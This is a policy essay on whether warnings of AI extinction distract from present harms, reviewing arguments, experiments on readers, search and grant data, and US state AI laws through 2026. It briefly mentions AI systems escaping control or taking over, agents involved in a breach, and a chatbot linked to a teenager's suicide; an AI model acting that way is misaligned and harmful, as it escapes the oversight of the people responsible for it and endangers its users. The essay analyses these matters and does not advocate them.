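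The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* applies the argument to war. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and another, "Where's Daddy?", to track them to their family homes. The army replied that such systems were only aids for its analysts. The article argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its owners perfectly. It does not entirely dismiss the researchers' fears, and it calls on governments to nationalise AI companies and agree on an international system to prevent proliferation.

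Gary Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023 but now makes a version of the distraction argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, fears that talk of extinction distracts from practical engineering, such as better testing and safeguards. Ng and Gebru both object to the distraction, but more money for testing would satisfy Ng without addressing most of Gebru's complaints.

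In 2023 critics drew most of their examples of present harms from AI ethics, including biased decisions, disinformation, loss of privacy and exploited workers. By 2026 military AI and data centres had become the most prominent examples, and Lennard presents them as the harms that talk of apocalypse encourages people to ignore. Both had become much more visible in the meantime, through the war in Gaza and local fights over data centres.

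The shift is one of emphasis, though. The *Nature* editors already worried about AI in war, and Gebru still talks about discrimination. She told CNN that hypothetical future machines and rivalry between countries draw attention away from algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. A few articles by different people also can't show how critics in general have changed their minds.

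### Finite attention

Most of these versions depend on the same four steps:

1. Attention to AI is limited, as are money and lawmakers' time.
2. Warnings of extinction win a share of them.
3. Present harms get less as a result.
4. The loss matters, because measures against extinction do little about present harms.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the most detailed case for the first step in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* magazine essay responding to the extinction statement. Three of the four writers are academics in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google. They observe that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every danger at once. People also take cues from each other about what to notice, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject. They compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid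 could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting them because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it to help with present problems, for example by detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. They object to the words "global priority" in the extinction statement. They argue that making one danger a priority necessarily diverts attention and resources from others, such as AI's biased decisions and its effects on workers and privacy.

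They go on to claim that giving priority to existential risk may damage work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They reason that a superintelligent AI would depend on people for its electricity and chips until somebody had automated mines, shipping, power stations and factories, and that each stage of that automation would give people a chance to intervene. In the meantime, work on scams and disinformation would also protect people against manipulation by a more capable system.

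This claim fits badly with the premise that attention is finite, since more attention to biased decisions would also leave less for loss of control. Work on present harms could avoid drawing attention away from preventing extinction only if it also did most of what prevention requires, and correcting a biased dataset does nothing to keep an AI agent inside a test environment. Richards and colleagues also assume that people will notice each stage in time, but investigators of the Hugging Face breach needed weeks to find out how large the attack had been. The agents still ran on computers and electricity that people supplied, so the breach does not refute the point about mines and power stations.

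### When a smaller share means less attention

An issue can lose part of its share of attention and still receive more attention than before. The quantity that matters to people harmed by AI is a product:

attention to present harms = total attention to AI × the share that goes to present harms

*Displacement* is an actual fall in attention or resources for one issue caused by a rise for another. The amount that goes to present harms is the total multiplied by their share, so it falls only if their share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows. If the total doubles, for example, their share has to fall by more than half. In the two invented cases below, the unit could be newspaper articles a week, and every article is about either present harms or extinction.

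| | Total attention to AI | Share for present harms | Attention to present harms | Attention to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| After, if the total grows a lot | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
| After, if the total grows a little | 110 | 60% | 66 | 44 |

The share of articles about present harms falls from 80 to 60 percent in both cases, so the share alone doesn't show whether that coverage grew or shrank. The number of these articles rises from 80 to 90 a week when the total grows to 150, but falls to 66 when the total grows to 110. For the number to stay at 80, the share would have to be about 53 percent with a total of 150, or about 73 percent with a total of 110.

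A critic can fairly reply that comparing the figures before and after the warnings is not enough. Suppose that ChatGPT would have raised the total to 150 without any warnings, and that present harms would have kept their 80 percent. They would then have had 120 articles a week, so the warnings displaced 30 of those articles even though coverage of present harms grew. But if the warnings brought in the extra 50 articles, present harms would have stayed at 80 without them, so the warnings added 10. The published articles are the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

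Whether the warnings take attention or money away from present harms also depends on whether the total is fixed. A news website can publish extra articles about extinction without dropping others, but a committee hearing has limited time. At the Bletchley summit, each of the three roundtables on extreme dangers could have covered fraud or discrimination instead. But if Britain held the summit only because of the warnings, they also led to its roundtable on AI's effects on society. Similarly, a foundation with a fixed budget has to take money from one cause to give more to another, whereas a donor who gives to AI research for the first time out of fear of extinction need not take anything from AI ethics.

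### The reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues

Critics had made the distraction argument mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion columns, and few academic papers had examined it. Swoboda and colleagues rewrote it as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects, including more hype about AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the researchers asked whether each effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

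| Claimed effect | Main objections |
|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment in it | ChatGPT explains the investment better, and more investment could also help with current problems |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Executives were powerful already, and in industries such as tobacco they used that power to play risks down |
| AI companies turn the debate towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies react quickly to current embarrassments, as Google did when it took a faulty image generator offline in 2024 |
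| Politicians write laws about future AI instead of present harms | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported". One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in this conclusion. The other six, including Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, work at universities or a military academy. Readers can check the paper's reasoning for bias because it is set out openly.

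Swoboda and colleagues' objection about investment holds up well. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as fear of extinction spread, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Their objection about company framing is much weaker. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that the company was restricting discussion of all harms rather than using existential risk as a distraction. OpenAI could have done both, and Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before the complaint became public.

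The Californian example is also weak evidence of what politicians attend to, because it covers only one legislative session. It shows that a politician could act on deepfakes while others were talking about extinction, but the following year Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models.

A bigger problem is that the reconstruction leaves out the step on which Richards and colleagues rely, that people have limited attention. This is not one of the four effects. Swoboda and colleagues address it when discussing the second premise, replying that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They suggest that a danger as large as extinction may even lead people to think about other risks. Their evidence is mainly a 2023 analysis by the researcher Erich Grunewald.

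They also concede that discussing existential risk could cause some distraction, in practice as well as in principle. This comes close to accepting the conclusion they set out to test, which was that such discussion distracts, without specifying how much. They actually reject a stronger claim, that the distraction is large. They explain that they wanted a plausible version of the argument rather than an exact account of any critic's views, and they leave out Whittaker's point about whose danger counts.

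### Which remedies serve both concerns

The distraction argument depends on present harms and extinction risks requiring different remedies. If the same laws protected people from both fraud and extinction, it would hardly matter which danger had persuaded politicians to pass them. The remedies do differ, but to varying degrees.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against existential risk |
|---|---|---|
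| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that no single victim can see | Gives early warning of systems that escape control |
| Independent audits | Can find bias and privacy violations | Can find dangerous abilities |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Works only through smaller accidents, since nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Compute thresholds | Miss most of the simple systems that decide about people's lives | Cover the most capable models |
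| Bias correction | Helps directly | Does almost nothing |
| Limits on open models | Could reduce deepfakes, but also outside scrutiny and competition | Could keep a dangerous model from spreading beyond recall |

The first three measures serve both concerns only if lawmakers write them to do so. If a reporting rule covered only disasters as large as those in Anthropic's draft bill, a company would not have to report that its hiring tool rejected women. Audits are limited in the same way, because an auditor who checks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen learns nothing about how it treats job applicants. Both kinds of audit can still share a legal right of access, trained auditors and a regulator who reads the results, all of which take years to build.

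A *compute threshold* limits a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as the 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's framework. The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm and COMPAS would have fallen far below it. An agency whose powers began at the threshold could not act against either system, even if people complained. That would matter little if another agency enforced discrimination law against smaller systems, but it would matter if the government had money for only one agency.

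Swoboda and colleagues give bias correction as an example of a real trade-off. Someone worried about current systems may want to spend a grant on removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may expect that to achieve nothing and want the grant spent on something else.

Preventing extinction and reducing present harms can conflict when it comes to open models. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on releasing models make sense for someone who wants to prevent an AI system from spreading across networks beyond human control, but say the same limits may hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. However, limits would also help some victims of present harms, because people have used openly available image models to make sexual deepfakes. Richards and colleagues also suggest that if funders made scientists fill in questionnaires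 about how their work might add to existential risk, the scientists might spend less time on whether their results are reproducible or their models reinforce social biases.

The two harms that became prominent by 2026 differ in how easily they fit into a common programme. Training more powerful models requires more data centres, so a resident who objects to one and a scientist who fears superintelligence could both support a slowdown. Military AI is harder to include, because research that makes AI follow its users' intentions more reliably would also make a targeting system more reliable, and the complaint in *The Nation* is about the people giving the orders. The article calls on governments to punish those who commit war crimes with AI, which research on controlling models would not achieve. Still, Richards and colleagues think everyone can agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain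 of command for nuclear weapons.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's objection to the terms "near-term" and "long-term" helps to explain this uneven pattern. A compute threshold selects systems by how advanced they are, and liability depends on whether a harm has already happened to someone who can prove it. An advanced chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide would fall under both rules, although most people would call the harm present. Classifying rules as near-term or long-term obscures such cases.

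In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Henrik Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the assessment of each risk from the politics of risk. For instance, a person can think extinction is unlikely without believing that everyone who warns of it is working for a company. Sætra and Danaher warned that governments may deal with neither kind of danger if the two sides do not discuss the risks properly.

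In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the division between present harms and existential risk. The familiar type of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, is a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the other type, called accumulative, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, a law against AI-powered disinformation would also help prevent an existential catastrophe.

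If Kasirzadeh is right, both the last step of the distraction argument and the case for concentrating on superintelligence are much weaker. But it is hard to know when harms have accumulated that far, or to predict which mixture of smaller harms would be permanent, because many societies have recovered from war, dictatorship and economic collapse. If any harm that might contribute counts as existential, the term no longer helps anyone decide which harms to prioritize. Swoboda and colleagues would mostly exclude the accumulative type, because they use "existential risk" primarily for extinction.

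### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has a stake in the subject. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accuses *Nature*'s editors of ignoring a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while some of its engineers put the real risk nearer one in 100. Price suggests that the standard for a danger to eight billion people should be at least as strict as in commercial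 aviation, where he assumes about one serious accident in ten million flights.

Price concludes that those who dismiss the danger of extinction bear the heavier burden of proof. Criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Similarly, anyone who wants to set aside the danger should have to be almost certain that it is negligible. Price argues that *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise for such certainty, since experts as eminent as Stuart Russell disagree with them. He calls their dismissal "little short of reckless" and objects to their comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

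The reply is effective against the editorial's demand that people stop talking about doomsday, but less so against Richards and colleagues, who agree that some research on the subject is worthwhile. Price's rule sets out when people may not ignore a danger, but not how much of a limited budget the danger should get. That also depends on how much a given sum would reduce the danger. Spending to address wrongful benefit decisions may achieve a lot because investigators know what went wrong, while nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system. Price accepts that choices about time and money are unavoidable. He thinks they are a reason for one community to work on both kinds of risk together, and that neglecting either would be a mistake.

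Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If one treats extinction as infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it outweighs every other problem. Price accepts this objection where the probabilities are tiny, but points out that experts' estimates for AI are not tiny.

The probability of extinction matters even if extinction is not treated as infinitely bad. The expected number of deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance that it happens. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 800, and a 10 percent chance gives 800 million. Almost anyone would put fraud and biased decisions ahead of extinction if the expected toll were 800, but at 800 million it would be hard to justify putting anything ahead of it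 except other dangers to whole populations. The priority given to extinction therefore depends heavily on the estimated probability, although these calculations leave out future generations and whether anything can be done about the risk.

### A dispute about the size of the risk

Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets, so whether the charge is fair to extinction warnings depends partly on how likely extinction is. Most people who use the distraction argument also think extinction very unlikely. Richards and colleagues call it "an extremely unlikely scenario", and Ng considers such fears closer to science fiction than to science. The AI researcher Sara Hooker said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she worries about misinformation and about who gets access to AI, and asked why people were so focused on one future event instead of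 on the evidence. Someone who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Evan Hubinger does, could accept everything these critics believe about present harms and still reject their priorities.

This explains much of the disagreement and suggests that more evidence about newspaper coverage would not end it. If newspapers had halved their coverage of present harms to make room for extinction, Hubinger could reply that the change was overdue. Ng could still call the coverage of extinction a waste even if it had displaced no coverage of present harms.

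Some versions of the argument do not depend on extinction being unlikely. *The Nation* calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons but still says the debate overlooks the dead in Gaza. Whittaker's objection would hold even if extinction were likely, because she asks why the suffering of poorer people was not enough to make governments act. A safety advocate could agree with her completely and still want governments to act on both extinction risk and present harms.

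Ball, who would rather challenge the industry's framing than argue over numbers, quotes Bender's complaint about how "expertise is being constructed" in the news. She says journalists believe people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore other critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Price wants the public to listen to experts, but if editors mostly choose those experts from among people who build AI, the probability estimates that reach the public will mostly come from people who already believed the technology could be extraordinarily powerful. Such an estimate can still be correct, and critics who reject it need reasons for a lower one.

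## Evidence on whether present harms have lost attention

People don't need to agree on how likely extinction is to find out whether warnings about it have drawn attention away from present harms. Most people on both sides have asserted an answer without looking for data. But two political scientists in Zurich ran experiments in which people read headlines, and an AI governance researcher collected figures on policy, web searches and grants. American states have since passed enough AI laws to show roughly which harms lawmakers focus on.

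### Experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all of them from real news stories in the style of *The New York Times*, so that people would respond to the content rather than the writing.

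Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing", each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this wording mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third used all three questions.

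The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
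| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 P values would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance, so the two researchers adjusted the P values upwards.

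The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not make it seem less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they made it seem more capable. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes it look more dangerous in general. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

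In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value just above the usual threshold for significance. Critics would predict such a fall if thinking about the end of humanity makes harms such as deepfakes seem trivial. The third, larger experiment did not repeat the result. A simple average of the two would be a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so a small effect remains possible. The impact question may also be a poor measure, because participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is hard to explain if they took the question literally.

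A more serious problem is that participants can give every danger a high rating, whereas the distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, by impact in the first experiment and by both impact and likelihood in the second. Rankings are a better test because one risk can only move up if another moves down. But the article reports results only for the ratings, and the third experiment dropped the rankings. The article's claim that present harms remain people's "top priorities" therefore needs support from the ranking data, which Hoes and Gilardi have made public.

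The experiments also tested a much weaker stimulus than the real warnings. People read five short items once and answered straight away, whereas agenda-setting is thought to work through weeks of repetition. The items also lacked the authority of a figure such as Elon Musk or Geoffrey Hinton. The control group read nothing, but a newspaper may print a story about extinction in place of one about benefit claimants. The participants were members of an online survey panel, not editors, legislators or grantmakers.

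Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, accepts the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted but considers the question open for institutions, funding and regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

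The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the experiments by admitting that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that the predicted distraction had not occurred either among individuals or among the campaigners who influence policy. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

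### Grunewald's data from 2023

Erich Grunewald examined institutions at the end of 2023, when the warnings were months old. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, though he was giving his own views, not his employer's. Swoboda and colleagues relied mainly on his analysis, so their verdict is not independent evidence.

Grunewald cited President Biden's executive order as evidence against the distraction argument because it covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that legislators' attention was shifting, called the order "quite comprehensive". Since June, members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference, though introducing a bill takes little effort.

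Grunewald counted the British summit as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said they would leave bias and misinformation to national governments and existing international talks. He found this reasonable, since a summit suits dangers that are global by nature. The organisers were also assuming that others would deal with bias and misinformation.

For web searches, he used Google data from January 2022 onwards. General interest in AI increases searches for both extinction and topics such as algorithmic bias, so his statistical model controlled for that interest and treated the remaining link between the two as the effect of interest in extinction. The estimates below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from its median level to about its 62nd percentile.

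| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change in searches after the spring of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |

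Grunewald tested 14 topics, people and organisations. For ten of them, the interval includes zero, so the data do not show whether there was any effect. He concluded that attention to extinction risk had not drawn interest away from present harms, with copyright as a possible exception, but added that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But his estimate for "AI ethics", though small, is also negative, and its interval also excludes zero.

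The two clearly positive estimates are for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Buolamwini founded. Both negative estimates are for topics. This pattern could be due to chance, but it would also make sense if reporters had asked critics to respond to the warnings. Someone who looks up Bender after reading her reply to the pause letter may learn about exploited workers, or may learn only that she disagrees with the letter.

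Searches for copyright still rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, but the model implies they would have risen more if fewer people had been interested in extinction.

Grunewald conceded that his model was not accurate, because other events could affect both kinds of search. For example, if a copyright lawsuit fell in a quiet month for extinction news, the model would count the coincidence as displacement. He also checked whether interest in extinction raised searches for well-known safety researchers. It did for Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the estimate for Paul Christiano was slightly negative. If the model can be wrong about Christiano, its estimate of −0.1 for AI ethics is weak evidence of displacement.

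His count of critics' Twitter followers is ambiguous in the same way as the searches for Bender. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender gained followers at least as fast during the warnings as before, and all three had sudden jumps. The critics therefore found a larger audience, but the count doesn't show what that audience read about.

Grant figures are more useful, because foundations have limited budgets. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

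Grunewald pointed out that grants take months to arrange, so a change of priorities might not have shown up yet. He also did not know whether two MacArthur Foundation grants in 2023 came before or after the warnings. The figures cover only three recipients, all fairly prominent.

Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss or air pollution. Some defenders of extinction warnings take this as a sign that worries about distraction are misplaced. Grunewald was less sure, because he suspected that few complain only because few environmentalists care solely about current damage. He thought perhaps more of them should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen, but it might have fallen faster without the focus on climate. He concluded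 that whether one concern distracts from another depends on the details of each case.

Grunewald thought that each of the five kinds of evidence was weak, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that warnings about AI risk had drawn attention away from present harms. That seems fair for 2023, but the evidence doesn't rule out a slower effect that would take years to show up in budgets and laws.

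### Laws passed by 2026

American state legislatures provide the best later evidence, because they pass many AI laws and their short sessions force them to set priorities. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) reports 84 for the first half of the year. The gap between the two 2026 counts is about twice the fall that Brennen found, so the totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law.

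States passed very few laws on advanced models, which suggests that warnings of extinction had not taken over the legislatures. Illinois passed one similar to earlier laws in California and New York, but with yearly outside audits added, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at companies that build such models. In the same period, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, out of more than 100 proposals. Only California and New York had passed one in 2025. Eight of the 14 came from states where Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, and six from states where Democrats did.

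Other laws from the first half of 2026 deal with automated decisions about people. At least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains that Colorado's law forbids insurers to deny coverage solely because of AI-generated data about a group, and requires a qualified person to make the final decision on any denial that an AI system recommends. Engine lobbies for startups and dislikes most of these rules, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the legislatures did.

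Lawmakers have also continued to address sexual deepfakes. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, and since May 2026 the law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including fake ones, within 48 hours. Washington state added its own laws on explicit deepfakes and on forged likenesses of real people.

The exception is discrimination, the harm at the centre of AI ethics. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. In 2024 Colorado passed the country's first general AI law, which would have required companies to assess their systems for bias and take reasonable care to prevent it. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one that mainly requires companies to notify people and disclose information.

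Opposition to Colorado's original law explains the state's retreat better than displacement does, although this is the strongest candidate for displacement in the legislative record, since protection against bias shrank while laws on catastrophic risk spread to a third state. Engine attributes the retreat to political pressure and to a lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, and a court had paused enforcement of the law. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that the governor was worried about harm to innovation on the day he signed it. None of these pressures depended on concern about extinction. Efforts to regulate algorithmic discrimination have also continued elsewhere. New York's Senate passed a bill against it in 2026 and sent it to the other chamber.

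Child safety replaced bias as the subject of much state AI legislation. An executive order from President Trump in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but said that the federal government should leave those on child safety and data centres alone. Brennen thinks this exception may have influenced what states passed, although both subjects would have been popular anyway. Lawmakers may have shifted their attention from people harmed by biased hiring tools to children harmed by chatbots. A comparison of "present harms" with "existential risk" would not show that shift, because both groups suffer present harms.

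Congress has moved more slowly. The House voted 267 to 117 for a children's online safety package that includes duties for chatbot companies. On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a stricter bill and also backed parental controls for chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn calling the House version "toothless". The two chambers disagree over how far platforms should be legally responsible for preventing harm to children. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* also reports that senators are negotiating a deal that would combine child protection with limits on state AI laws. Such a deal could leave victims of other present harms without their state's protection, but the technology industry has wanted those limits for its own reasons.

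### After the warnings of September 2026

Most state sessions ended before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the laws from the first half of the year cannot reflect it. California's legislature finished on 31 August, and only Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions on its bills remained. On 10 September, the week Coxon resigned, Newsom signed more than ten bills on young people's safety online. One requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks and, in some cases, to tell parents when a child threatens self-harm. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, publicly supported the bill.

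On 30 September, while the extinction debate was still in the news, Newsom signed laws to protect workers. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* lists a ban on using biometric data to predict employees' emotions and a requirement that employers tell staff in writing when AI causes a mass layoff. Another law, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to discipline or fire people solely on the basis of an automated system, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier version the year before. He signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026).

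New York followed with wider restrictions on companion chatbots for children (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 28 October 2026).

So the warnings did not stop governors from acting on present harms. However, signing bills is an easy test to pass, because a governor can sign a dozen in a morning, and Newsom, who is considering a run for president, had reasons to be seen doing it. Committee time is much scarcer. The legislative sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first that most state lawmakers have planned since September. A drop in hearings on fraud, bias or working conditions in those sessions would be better evidence of lost attention than anything from 2026.

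The evidence on news coverage is mostly opinion. A Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the extinction story, and complained that it distracted from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argued that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI may well kill everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. Both opinions are about extinction, so if that was right, the argument over it had pushed other subjects aside. Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint that the media ignore critics, which also fits this impression.

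These writers follow AI news closely, but when so many headlines are about extinction, it is hard to notice whether there are fewer articles about facial recognition than in August. No published count of articles or searches for September 2026 appears to separate extinction from other harms. Such a count would not be hard to make, because Allaham and colleagues have already sorted thousands of articles by the harms they mention and could do the same for each week.

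Attention to AI could also displace attention to other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey in which AI ranked low among public issues, although most people favour strong rules for it. If AI has risen in that ranking since, some of the attention must have come from other subjects, such as health care or climate change. Warnings of extinction could then have greatly reduced attention to people affected by those issues without reducing attention to the victims of biased algorithms.

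### Inside companies and funding bodies

Companies have cut teams that worked on present harms. Musk dismissed Twitter's machine-learning ethics group in November 2022, shortly after buying the company. Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in autumn 2022 and laid off the rest in early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to work on generative AI.

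The dates and the companies involved make displacement an unlikely explanation. The cuts at Twitter and Microsoft came before the pause letter. Meta made its cut after the 2023 statements, but its leaders had dismissed fears of extinction, and the staff did not move to safety research. Musk's case fits displacement best, because he had warned about extinction for years and signed the pause letter four months after the dismissals, but he also got rid of about half of Twitter's employees at the time. OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI did not last either, so within companies, both kinds of research seem to have lost resources to products more than to each other.

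In 2025, the U.S. agency that houses the AI safety institute rewrote its agreement with outside scientists and deleted both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from it. That April, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation and on diversity. Researchers on present harms lost funding, but the administration that cut it was hostile to their subject and no friendlier to warnings of extinction.

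Britain gives more support to the claim that warnings about AI risk have drawn attention away from present harms. The 2023 warnings helped steer the country's AI institute towards extreme dangers, which probably made it easier for the government to rule out work on bias there in 2025. But the government might have dropped that work anyway, because it wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security.

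Work on extinction and work on present harms are mostly funded by different private donors, which limits direct competition for money. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation supports work on extinction, while Ford and MacArthur support work on present harms. Donors who care about present harms have also become more ambitious. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme covering democracy, education, work, culture and security.

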